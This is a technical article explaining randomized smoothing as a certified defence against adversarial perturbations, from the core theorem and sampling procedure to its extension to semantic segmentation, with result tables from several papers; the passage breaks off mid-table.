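# Randomized smoothing beyond image classification, from segmentation and object detection to point clouds and speech

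## How randomized smoothing certifies a single label

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to the input cannot change a machine-learning model's output. It runs an ordinary model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. The larger the share of copies that produce this answer, the larger the input change it is proven to withstand. Researchers developed the method in 2018 and 2019 for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. They have since extended it to models that label every pixel, draw boxes around objects, process three-dimensional scans or transcribe speech.

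Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial perturbations, which are changes δ that an attacker adds to an input x, so small that x + δ looks the same to a person, but the model gives a different and wrong answer. The usual measure of a perturbation's size is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all input values. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale.

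Most defences against such attacks are empirical. Their designers train a model to withstand known attacks, and stronger attacks have broken many of these defences soon after publication. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can succeed. Before smoothing, most certification methods analysed a network's internals, often layer by layer, and none of these methods had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so the proof does not depend on the network's size or design.

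Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced the first version, called PixelDP, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds randomness to database queries so that changing one record shifts the distribution of answers only slightly. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A noise layer inside the network then limits how far a small perturbation can move each label's average score, and the prediction is safe if the top label's lowest possible score is still above the highest possible score of every other label. This bound was valid but loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) replaced it with an exact one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and nearly all later work in the field builds on their version.

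### The theorem

Call the ordinary network the base model, f. The smoothed model, g, returns whichever class f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, perturbs every input value independently:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Suppose that under this noise f returns its most frequent class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is no smaller than p_B. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns A for every perturbed input x + δ whose δ has an ℓ2 norm below

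R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, and it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and a picture gets the label "dog" in 90% of noisy runs and "wolf" in 5%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73.

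In practice people mostly use a simpler form. The other classes together cannot have more than 1 − p_A of the vote, and setting p_B to that value reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For the dog this gives 0.64, a little less than before. The radius shrinks more when the vote is split among many classes. With 45% for the leader and 20% for the runner-up, the two-class formula still certifies about 0.36σ, while the simple form certifies nothing, because it needs a majority. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* why people still use the simple form. The two-class formula requires bounds on several classes at once, and dividing the allowed error naively among a thousand classes leaves each bound only a thousandth of it. They instead combine the unlikely classes into a few groups and divide the allowed error among the groups.

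The noisy copies of x form a round Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. For small δ the two clouds overlap almost entirely. From measurements on the first cloud, we know only that f answers A on a share p_A of the points. The proof uses this to work out how small A's share of the second cloud could be.

Imagine an opponent who may design f freely, provided that it keeps its share p_A on the first cloud. The opponent will put the label A on points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second, so that as much of A's support as possible disappears when the centre moves. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ. The worst possible f is therefore a flat cut at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and a rival class on the far side.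 To leave a share p_A of the first cloud on the near side, the cut has to stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre towards it by the length of δ reduces A's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two classes the opponent uses a second cut for the runner-up, whose share grows as A's shrinks, and the point where the shares meet gives the full formula.

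Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base model consistent with the observed vote shares makes g give a different answer, so vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. But a real network need not resemble this worst-case model. In one example they construct, g returns the same class everywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. The gap between what smoothing certifies and what attackers can achieve remained open in 2025, and Delattre and colleagues tried to narrow it by also using a limit on how fast the base model's output can change.

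### From votes to a radius

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with a routine called CERTIFY. The routine first runs a small number n0 of noisy copies of the input through the base model (100 in their experiments) and takes the most frequent class as its guess for A. It then draws n fresh copies (100,000 in their experiments) and counts how many receive that class. The second batch has to be fresh because the class may have come out on top partly by chance, and reusing the first batch would tend to inflate the estimate of its probability. From the count, the routine computes a lower bound L on p_A. If L exceeds one half, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise it abstains, giving no certified answer for this input.

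The lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical method from 1934. For k votes out of n, it is the value of p_A at which the probability of getting k or more votes is exactly α. Smaller values would make such a count even less likely, so the routine rules them out. The failure probability α is the allowed chance of a false certificate, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies are classified as "dog", the bound is about 0.897 and the radius about 1.26σ, only slightly below the 1.28σ for a true share known to be 90%.

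It becomes large when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all n copies agree, p_A might still be slightly below 1. The chance of n agreeing votes is p_A to the power n, and setting that equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n). No certificate can then exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), however robust the model really is. With α = 0.001 the formula gives these ceilings:

| Sample count n | Lower bound on p_A if all votes agree | Largest possible radius |
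|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Each tenfold increase in computation buys less than the one before. A radius of 4σ takes roughly 220,000 unanimous votes. Relaxing α helps little, since it enters the formula only through its n-th root. The practical way to a larger radius is a larger σ, and that costs accuracy, because more noise destroys more of the picture. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues from 2019 show both effects. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly and certifies at the stated radius:

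| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros occur because a finite number of samples limits the largest radius that can be certified. With n = 100,000, that limit is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.50, so certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at those radii.

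Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in the 2019 experiments of Cohen and colleagues. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that speeds up certification nearly tenfold. Getting only a prediction from the smoothed model is much faster than certifying it, because a second routine, PREDICT, needs only enough votes to tell the top class from the runner-up. With 100 noisy copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image, labelled 65% of test images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

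### What the certificate covers

The guarantee is statistical. The formula for the radius is exact, but the estimate of p_A can be too high, and then CERTIFY may return a larger radius than the one within which the smoothed model is robust. The chance of this is at most α for each input. Cohen and colleagues computed a lower bound on their certified accuracy over 500 images, corrected for these errors, and found it almost indistinguishable from the uncorrected figure.

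The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, so running the original network on a certified image carries no guarantee. Nor does a certificate mean that the label is right. A smoothed model can be provably stable in calling a dog a wolf, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct labels. Just inside the radius, an attacker may be able to push A's share down to barely more than half. The ideal smoothed model still answers A, but PREDICT, working from a limited number of votes, will often abstain.

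The certified radius is measured in the space where the noise is added. Image pipelines usually standardize each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which for ImageNet is about 0.225. If the noise is added after that step, the radius is in standardized units, and a radius of 0.5 equals about 0.11 in the original pixel values. Cohen and colleagues added the noise before standardizing, so their radii need no conversion. Anyone comparing two published radii has to check where the noise was added and how large the images are. The formula does not include the number of pixels, but larger images stay recognizable under heavier noise. For example, if an image's width and height are doubled, averaging each two-by-two block of pixels before applying the old base model halves the noise, so σ can double, and the certified radius doubles with it.

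### Base models that tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base model, but it is useless for one that fails on noisy inputs, and the noise is large. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 × 3 values, about 150,000, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 norm near 97. That is almost 200 times the radius of 0.5 that it is used to certify. If a network was trained only on clean photographs, its predictions vary under this noise, so p_A falls and the radius shrinks or vanishes.

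The older remedy is to train the base model on noisy images. Lecuyer and colleagues did this, and Cohen and colleagues followed, adding Gaussian noise at the same σ they later used for certification. Certified accuracy dropped when the training and certification noise levels differed, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. But this remedy requires retraining every existing model, possibly once for each noise level.

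*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the trained classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it, a second network that tries to remove the Gaussian noise from each copy before the classifier receives it. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form a new base model, and the certificate covers the smoothed version of that combination. The denoiser does not have to find or undo the attacker's perturbation, which would be much harder. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, an off-the-shelf classifier reached 4% certified accuracy without a denoiser and 33% with one, or 31% when the denoiser was trained without access to the classifier's internals. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52% in the same comparison.

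Better denoisers changed that. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a strong existing classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to recover pictures from Gaussian noise. With no further training, the combination reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The classifier also contributed to this result, since it was far stronger than the one in the 2019 experiments, and the pipeline drew on extra training data. The advantage faded at larger radii. At radius 3.0 they certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained model in their comparison. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, later traced part of the remaining loss to the denoiser. Its errors in estimating the noise leave traces in the cleaned picture,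 so the classifier still receives images unlike those it was trained on. They trained the classifier on the worst such errors they could find and reported higher certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller benchmarks. Both remedies can be used for other kinds of input if someone can train the base model, or a denoiser, on that data.

### Assumptions that other tasks break

The method so far assumes a single output. A model that labels each pixel of a photograph produces perhaps a million, and a failure probability that is harmless for one label adds up across all of them. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) addresses this problem.

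The vote also needs a small set of possible answers, so that many noisy runs can return the same one. The corner of a box around a pedestrian is a pair of numbers, and two runs will rarely return exactly the same pair. A speech recognizer may produce a slightly different sentence each time. In both cases, there may be no majority answer.

The theorem also assumes an attacker who adds small changes to the input values. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees looks harmless but changes almost every pixel, and the ℓ2 norm of the difference can be many times larger than any radius in the tables above.

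## Semantic segmentation and the problem of certifying millions of pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Automated driving and medical imaging rely on it. Images in Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of urban street scenes with 19 classes, measure 1024 × 2048 pixels, so a segmentation model outputs N = 2,097,152 labels per image.

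Fischer and colleagues were the first to apply randomized smoothing to semantic segmentation, in 2021, with an algorithm called SegCertify. A perturbation of the image acts on all pixels together, so a useful certificate has to hold for many pixels at once. More direct approaches fail because a single unstable pixel can invalidate the certificate for the whole image, and because small chances of error add up over millions of tests. SegCertify avoids both problems.

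### Why the direct routes fail

The most direct approach treats the whole label map as one class. CERTIFY, the sampling routine of Cohen and colleagues, could then count votes for whole maps the way it counts votes for "dog" and "wolf". But two noisy runs produce the same map only if every pixel gets the same label in both. If one pixel at the edge of a kerb is labelled "road" in half the runs and "sidewalk" in the other half, no map can have a majority, and CERTIFY abstains for the whole image. The approach fails even without such a pixel. If every pixel kept its usual label with probability 0.999999, independently of the others, all 2.1 million pixels would keep their usual labels in only about 12% of runs.

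The obvious alternative is to run CERTIFY separately for each pixel. Every pixel then has its own majority class and radius, so the unstable kerb pixel no longer disrupts the vote elsewhere. But it still limits the guarantee for the whole map, which holds only within the smallest radius of any pixel. That radius is close to zero when a pixel's vote is nearly tied, and if CERTIFY abstains on the pixel, there is no radius.

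Errors also accumulate across pixels. With α = 0.001 for each certificate, 2.1 million pixels allow about 2,100 false certificates on average. The probability of at least one false certificate, called the family-wise error rate, could be close to 1. Testing each of the N pixels at the stricter level α/N limits this probability to α, but stricter tests need a larger number of noisy copies.

According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), the pixel-by-pixel approach fails because certifying all pixels with overall confidence 1 − α takes too many samples. Most of those samples are needed because of the unstable pixels, though. At level α/N, 31 unanimous votes are enough to show that a pixel's top class has more than half of the vote, but if the true share is 51%, showing this takes more than 90,000 votes.

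### One threshold for all pixels

SegCertify gives up on the unstable pixels and certifies the others. It uses an abstention threshold τ, the share of noisy runs that must agree on a pixel's class before the smoothed model commits to it. For pixel i, the smoothed model is

g_i(x) = c_i if P(f_i(x + ε) = c_i) > τ, and otherwise an abstention,

where f_i is the base model's label for that pixel and c_i is the label that it returns most often under the noise. The threshold is at least 0.5 and below 1. All pixels that pass it get the same certified radius,

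R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

which is about 0.67σ for τ = 0.75 and 1.64σ for τ = 0.95.

The proof treats each passing pixel i separately. The function f_i, which takes in a whole image and returns the label of pixel i, is an ordinary classifier whose top class has a share p_i greater than τ. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, that class keeps its majority under every δ with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p_i). Since p_i is greater than τ, this includes every δ with a norm below R. The same reasoning applies to every other passing pixel, so a single δ with a norm below R cannot change the majority class of any of them. The argument does not cover pixels on which the model abstains.

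The published theorem is worded a little more strongly. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* as a guarantee that the thresholded output g_i itself stays the same. But the argument only guarantees that the class keeps its majority, not that its share stays above τ. If a pixel's share is 0.76 and τ is 0.75, an attacker at the edge of the radius may be able to reduce the share to 0.51. The class still has a majority, but the model abstains. An attack within the radius can therefore turn a certified label into an abstention, but not into a different label. For τ = 0.75, an initial share above about 0.91 rules out abstention too.

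A deployed model may receive an image that has already been attacked. The certificate still helps because distance is symmetric. If the received image is within R of the clean one, every pixel certified on the received image has the same majority class on the clean one.

Because the threshold is shared, a pixel with 99.9% of the votes gets the same radius as one with 76%, although certifying it separately could give a radius more than four times as large. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the fixed threshold as a more conservative form of smoothing that makes a global guarantee possible. It also lets the user choose the radius before seeing the image, and a pixel with inconsistent votes does not reduce that radius.

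The proof does not require the labels to form an image. Fischer and colleagues also applied the method to three-dimensional point clouds, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same threshold and theorem to maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier's decision.

### Two million tests at once

Like CERTIFY, SegCertify estimates the true shares from two batches of noisy copies. It guesses each c_i from the first n0 copies (10 in the published image experiments), then counts the votes for that guess in n new copies. Each copy yields one vote per pixel, so the number of model runs does not grow with the number of pixels.

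The next step is a one-sided binomial test for each pixel. If the guessed label received k of the n votes, the test computes the probability of k or more votes under the assumption that its true share is exactly τ:

p-value = P(Binomial(n, τ) ≥ k).

A very small p-value is strong evidence that the share is above τ. A false positive means committing to a label whose true share is τ or less. SegCertify has to keep the probability of any such error in the image below α.

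Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to do this, certifies a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N. Each unstable pixel is then wrongly certified with probability at most α/N. Since there are at most N unstable pixels, the probability of wrongly certifying any of them is at most α.

Holm's method has the same guarantee but certifies at least as many pixels. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), then α/(N − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and the model abstains on that pixel and all later ones. If M pixels have a true share of τ or less, certifying any of them would be a mistake. Before Holm's method certifies the first of these, it can have certified at most the N − M other pixels, so its threshold is still at most α/M. A mistake therefore requires one of M p-values to fall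 below α/M, which has probability at most α.

Neither proof assumes that the pixels are independent. This is essential, because all pixels share the same noisy copies and neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

Computing a confidence interval for every pixel would also work, but it is a harder problem than necessary. With Bonferroni correction, intervals and threshold tests lead to the same decisions, because the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at level α/N lies above τ exactly when the p-value is below α/N. However, valid intervals must bound all N shares simultaneously, including those of pixels on which the model will abstain anyway. A fixed threshold requires only a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, and Holm's method can relax the test for the remaining pixels as others pass.

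For a Cityscapes image with α = 0.001, the first level α/N is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With n = 100 and τ = 0.75, a unanimous pixel has a p-value of 0.75^100, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and passes. Under Bonferroni correction, a pixel with 98 votes also passes, but one with 97 fails. A threshold of 75% therefore requires 98% of the sampled votes, because the correction accounts for testing two million pixels. Holm's method raises the level as pixels pass, so 97 votes suffice once about 77% of the pixels have passed, and 96 votes suffice once about 97% have.

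Fischer and colleagues also considered a version that limits the probability of more than k false positives to α. The simplest form tests each pixel at level (k + 1)α/N. The expected number of false positives is then at most (k + 1)α, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k + 1 or more is at most α. Fischer and colleagues tried values of k from a single component up to 1% of all components. For a Cityscapes image, setting k to 0.1% allows about 2,100 false positives and raises the test level for each pixel to roughly 10⁻⁶. The user does not learn which certified pixels are false positives, and 2,100 adjacent pixels could cover a distant pedestrian.

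### How many noisy copies a threshold needs

The number of copies limits the threshold that SegCertify can use. Even if all n copies agree on a pixel, its p-value is τ^n, and this must be no larger than α/N for the first pixel to pass. The smallest workable sample count is therefore

n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

With α = 0.001 this gives the following minimums for a single label and for a Cityscapes image:

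| Threshold τ | Certified radius | Copies for one label | Copies for 2,097,152 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 25 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 66 | 204 |
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 135 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 688 | 2,136 |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 6,905 | 21,454 |

Going from one label to two million only triples the number of copies required, because that number grows with the logarithm of N. Doubling the number of pixels again would add about 14 copies at τ = 0.95, while raising τ would add far more.

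With fewer copies than the minimum, no pixel can be certified. With n = 100, a pixel fails the test once τ exceeds about 0.81, even if all the copies agree on its class. Holm's method then stops at its first comparison, and the model abstains on the entire image, however stable the base model is. This explains why Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies for τ = 0.95, where 100 had been enough for τ = 0.75. With 500 copies, a pixel still passes the Bonferroni level if one copy disagrees, but not if two do.

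### Results on street scenes and everyday photographs

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify with HRNetV2, an established segmentation network, on 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context. They used 59 classes from Pascal Context, which has more varied scenes than Cityscapes. They trained the base model on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. The main runs used n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001.

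They report accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label, and mean intersection over union (mean IoU). The IoU of a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If a model finds half of a pedestrian and marks nothing else as pedestrian, the IoU is 0.5. Mean IoU averages over classes, so the pole class counts as much as the road class, while accuracy depends mostly on the classes that cover the most pixels.

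These are the 2021 results at full resolution:

| Images | Model | σ | R | Accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Undefended | – | – | 0.97 | 0.81 | – |
| Cityscapes | Base model on clean images | – | – | 0.91 | 0.57 | – |
| Cityscapes | Smoothed | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 11% |
| Cityscapes | Smoothed | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 40% |
| Pascal Context | Undefended | – | – | 0.77 | 0.42 | – |
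| Pascal Context | Base model on clean images | – | – | 0.53 | 0.18 | – |
| Pascal Context | Smoothed | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 22% |
| Pascal Context | Smoothed | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 41% |

On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, certification lowers accuracy by nine points compared with the undefended network. Training the base model on noisy images accounts for six of those points. Mean IoU falls further, from 0.81 to 0.59, and all of that loss comes from the base model, since the smoothed model scores slightly higher than its base model does on clean images.

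Results are weaker on Pascal Context. The undefended network's accuracy is only 0.77, and training with noise lowers it by 24 points before certification begins. The smoothed model labels little more than half of the pixels correctly and abstains on 22%. Pascal Context also has 59 classes instead of 19, so the votes at a pixel can split in more ways.

At σ = 0.50, the results collapse on both datasets, partly because the base model was never trained for so much noise. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed that the images were still partly readable at this noise level. They used a denoiser and a different segmentation network to reach a certified accuracy of 0.65 on Cityscapes. They also ran SegCertify at σ = 1.0, where its Cityscapes accuracy was 0.06 although it abstained on only 31% of pixels, fewer than at σ = 0.50.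 The smoothed model's labels were wrong but stable enough to be certified on more than half of the pixels, so a low abstention rate does not by itself indicate good segmentation.

Shrinking the image inside the base model recovers much of the accuracy lost at high noise. At half scale and σ = 0.50, Fischer and colleagues certified an accuracy of 0.86 and a mean IoU of 0.54 on Cityscapes, with 10% abstention, compared with 0.34 and 0.06 at full scale. Halving the width and height also roughly halves the noise, so the network received noise of about 0.25, the level used in training. Shrinking removes much less of the street scene than of the noise, because neighbouring pixels mostly show the same thing. At half scale, the undefended network's accuracy drops only from 0.97 to 0.96, and its mean IoU from 0.81 to 0.76. As long as the shrinking happens after the noise is added, it is part of the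 base model, and the radius of 0.34 applies to the full-size image.

Raising τ is another way to a larger radius. Anani and colleagues reran SegCertify in 2024 with the original weights, on 200 images per dataset at full resolution. These are their results on Cityscapes:

| σ | τ | n | R | Accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 12% |
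| 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 39% |

At the training noise level, using five times as many noisy copies increased the radius by a factor of about 2.4 and lowered accuracy by three points. Doubling the noise at full scale gave a smaller radius than using more copies did, and it lowered accuracy by 48 points. At σ = 0.25, most pixels evidently have nearly unanimous votes, so a stricter threshold removes few of them.

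At σ = 0.25, the rerun's accuracy is close to the 2021 figure, but its mean IoU is much lower. Anani and colleagues report 0.37 for the smoothed model and 0.39 for the base model, compared with 0.59 and 0.57 in 2021. The weights are the same and the accuracies are close, which suggests that most of the gap comes from how IoU was averaged. Fischer and colleagues averaged over images as well as classes. Mean IoU figures from different papers on certified segmentation are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same formula.

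### What a radius of 0.17 means on a large image

Fischer and colleagues scaled pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values, three per pixel. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of norm 0.17 evenly over all of them, each value changes by 0.17 divided by the square root of 6.3 million, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵. This is less than a fiftieth of one step on the usual 255-step scale, so rounding the image to whole steps removes the change.

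An attacker can also concentrate the same budget on fewer values, shifting about 1,800 of the 6.3 million by one step each, or a single value by 43 steps. Turning one pixel from black to white in all three colours has a norm of 1.73, about ten times the certified radius. Changes to the whole scene are also too large. Brightening the image by a single step has a norm of almost 10, nearly 60 times the radius. The certificate therefore does not cover a sticker on a road sign or a change of light.

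The radius is still meaningful, because an attacker who can compute the most harmful direction needs to change the image very little. Fischer and colleagues demonstrated an attack on the undefended network within an ℓ2 norm of 0.16, just inside the radius of 0.17 that SegCertify certifies. The guarantee covers digital attacks of this kind, in which someone makes tiny changes directly to the pixel values.

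A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.17, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about 4 × 10⁻⁴, more than six times as much as on a Cityscapes image. If an attacker may change every value by up to a fixed amount, the largest possible ℓ2 norm of the perturbation grows with the size of the image, while the certified radius R depends only on σ and τ.

### Where the model abstains

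Abstentions are not spread evenly over the picture. Anani and colleagues separated pixels close to a border between two classes from the rest and measured how often SegCertify abstained on each group, over 100 images per dataset at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75:

| Images | Near a border | Elsewhere | All pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19.3% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| ACDC (driving in snow, rain, fog and at night) | 35.0% | 20.2% | 21.8% |
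| Pascal Context | 26.8% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| COCO-Stuff (varied scenes, 171 classes) | 26.4% | 20.5% | 21.7% |

On Cityscapes, a pixel near a border between classes is almost four times as likely to go without a label as one elsewhere. Certified accuracy is 0.71 near borders and 0.92 elsewhere. Noise blurs the position of a border, so the base model places it slightly differently in each run, and the labels of nearby pixels change. These are often the pixels that matter for a driving system, because the outline of a pedestrian determines how much room is left to pass and the edge of the kerb marks where the road ends.

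The Cityscapes averages imply that border pixels make up roughly 15% of the image and 40% of the abstentions, so more than half of the abstentions occur inside objects or surfaces. On the other datasets, the abstention rates away from borders are about 20%, and the contrast with borders is weaker. The ACDC figures come from the model trained on Cityscapes, without any ACDC images, so they also show how many certificates are lost when the weather or light differs from the training data.

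SegCertify abstains most often on small and rare classes. In the rerun on 200 Cityscapes images, it abstained on 7% of all pixels, but the average abstention rate per class was 21%. The overall rate is lower because a few classes with large, stable surfaces fill most of a street scene. Anani and colleagues found that abstained pixels alternated between "building" and "vegetation" among the most common pairs of labels, a confusion that rarely matters to a driver, but also between "building" and "person".

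## Segmentation with fewer abstentions and other kinds of guarantee

SegCertify leaves a pixel without a label whenever no class passes the threshold τ, which happens to about a fifth of pixels on varied scenes. Some researchers have tried to recover these pixels with coarser labels or cleaner input images. Others have changed the guarantee so that it limits how many pixel labels one attack can change, or covers only random perturbations. Papers often report these results side by side, although the guarantees behind them differ.

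### Coarser labels

Many unstable pixels alternate between related classes. Anani and colleagues found recurring sets of classes among the pixels on which SegCertify abstained, such as grass, mountain and sky in Pascal Context, or dirt, grass, gravel and sand in COCO-Stuff. Their 2024 method, AdaptiveCertify, arranges the classes in a tree and certifies such pixels under a broader label. In the Cityscapes tree, "bus" belongs to "vehicle", which belongs to "dynamic obstacle".

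Suppose 100 noisy runs label a pixel "car" 55 times, "truck" 30 times and "bus" 15 times. At τ = 0.75, SegCertify abstains because "car" has only 55% of the votes. If the three classes are merged into "vehicle", all 100 votes agree, which is enough to pass even the strictest test level for a Cityscapes image. The pixel then gets the label "vehicle" with the usual radius of 0.67σ. Within that radius, an attacker may still be able to change the most common label from "car" to "truck", but "vehicle" keeps its majority.

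AdaptiveCertify chooses each pixel's level from the first batch of n0 noisy copies because this choice, like SegCertify's guess for a pixel's class, must not depend on the votes that the test counts. At each pixel, the algorithm averages the network's class probabilities over the batch and takes the difference between the two highest averages. Pixels with a large difference stay at the finest level, and those with smaller differences move to coarser levels according to preset thresholds. If the example pixel's averages resemble its vote shares, the difference is about 0.25. The pixel then moves to "vehicle" if this is below the threshold for exact classes but above the next one.

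The algorithm then draws n new copies, translates each label into its ancestor at the chosen level, and runs SegCertify's tests. Once the levels are fixed, the network and the translation together form another base model, so the proof still applies. A deployed system would choose the levels again on an attacked image, and the attack might change them, but the two outputs cannot contradict each other. "Vehicle" keeps more than half of the vote within the radius, so some votes must count toward both "vehicle" and any label that passes the threshold τ on the attacked image. In a tree, that label can only be "vehicle" itself, a label inside it such as "truck", or a label above it such as "dynamic obstacle".

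Coarser labels are easier to certify but less informative. Labelling every pixel "everything" would give perfect certified accuracy. Anani and colleagues therefore score each correctly certified pixel by its information gain,

1 − log G / log C,

where C is the number of exact classes and G is the number of them that the certified label covers. Wrong labels and abstentions score zero, and the final score is the average over all pixels. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, an exact label earns 1, a label covering three classes earns 0.63 and one covering six earns 0.39. If all labels are exact, the score equals certified accuracy.

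These are the 2024 results on 100 images per dataset, at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75:

| Images | Abstention, SegCertify | Abstention, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

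AdaptiveCertify removes 22% to 35% of the abstentions, but information gain rises by only one or two points. The recovered pixels get partial credit, and only if the broader label is right. Other pixels may lose credit because the algorithm can move them to a coarser level even when their exact class would have passed. Anani and colleagues chose the thresholds for each dataset to maximize information gain, so a score below SegCertify's was unlikely.

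The value of a coarser label depends on its use. A driving system that only needs to know whether a surface is drivable loses little when "car" becomes "vehicle". The method cannot help with a pixel whose predicted label alternates between "building" and "person" unless the tree has a group containing both. Some classes, such as "road" in ACDC, have no parent, so their results stay the same.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also changes what the votes are about. An explanation map scores each pixel by its influence on a classifier's decision, and these scores are real numbers that rarely repeat between noisy runs. The paper marks the highest-scoring pixels as important and the rest as unimportant, which turns the map into a two-class segmentation that SegCertify's tests can handle. The certificate guarantees that a small perturbation cannot change whether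 a certified pixel is marked important, but not that the explanation correctly describes how the classifier works.

### Denoising before segmentation

A denoiser can reduce the confusion that noise causes. In 2023, Laousy and colleagues introduced DenoiseCertify, which applies the diffusion denoising of Carlini and colleagues to segmentation. For each noisy copy, it finds the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, rescales the copy to fit that step, and uses the diffusion model to predict the clean image in one pass. A segmentation network then labels the denoised image, and SegCertify's tests follow as before.

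They report an average gain over SegCertify of 21 points in certified accuracy and 14 points in mean IoU. Behind these averages are three noise levels on two datasets, with very different results. Each cell gives certified accuracy, then mean IoU:

| Images | σ | SegCertify, HRNet | Denoiser, same HRNet | Denoiser, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.41 |
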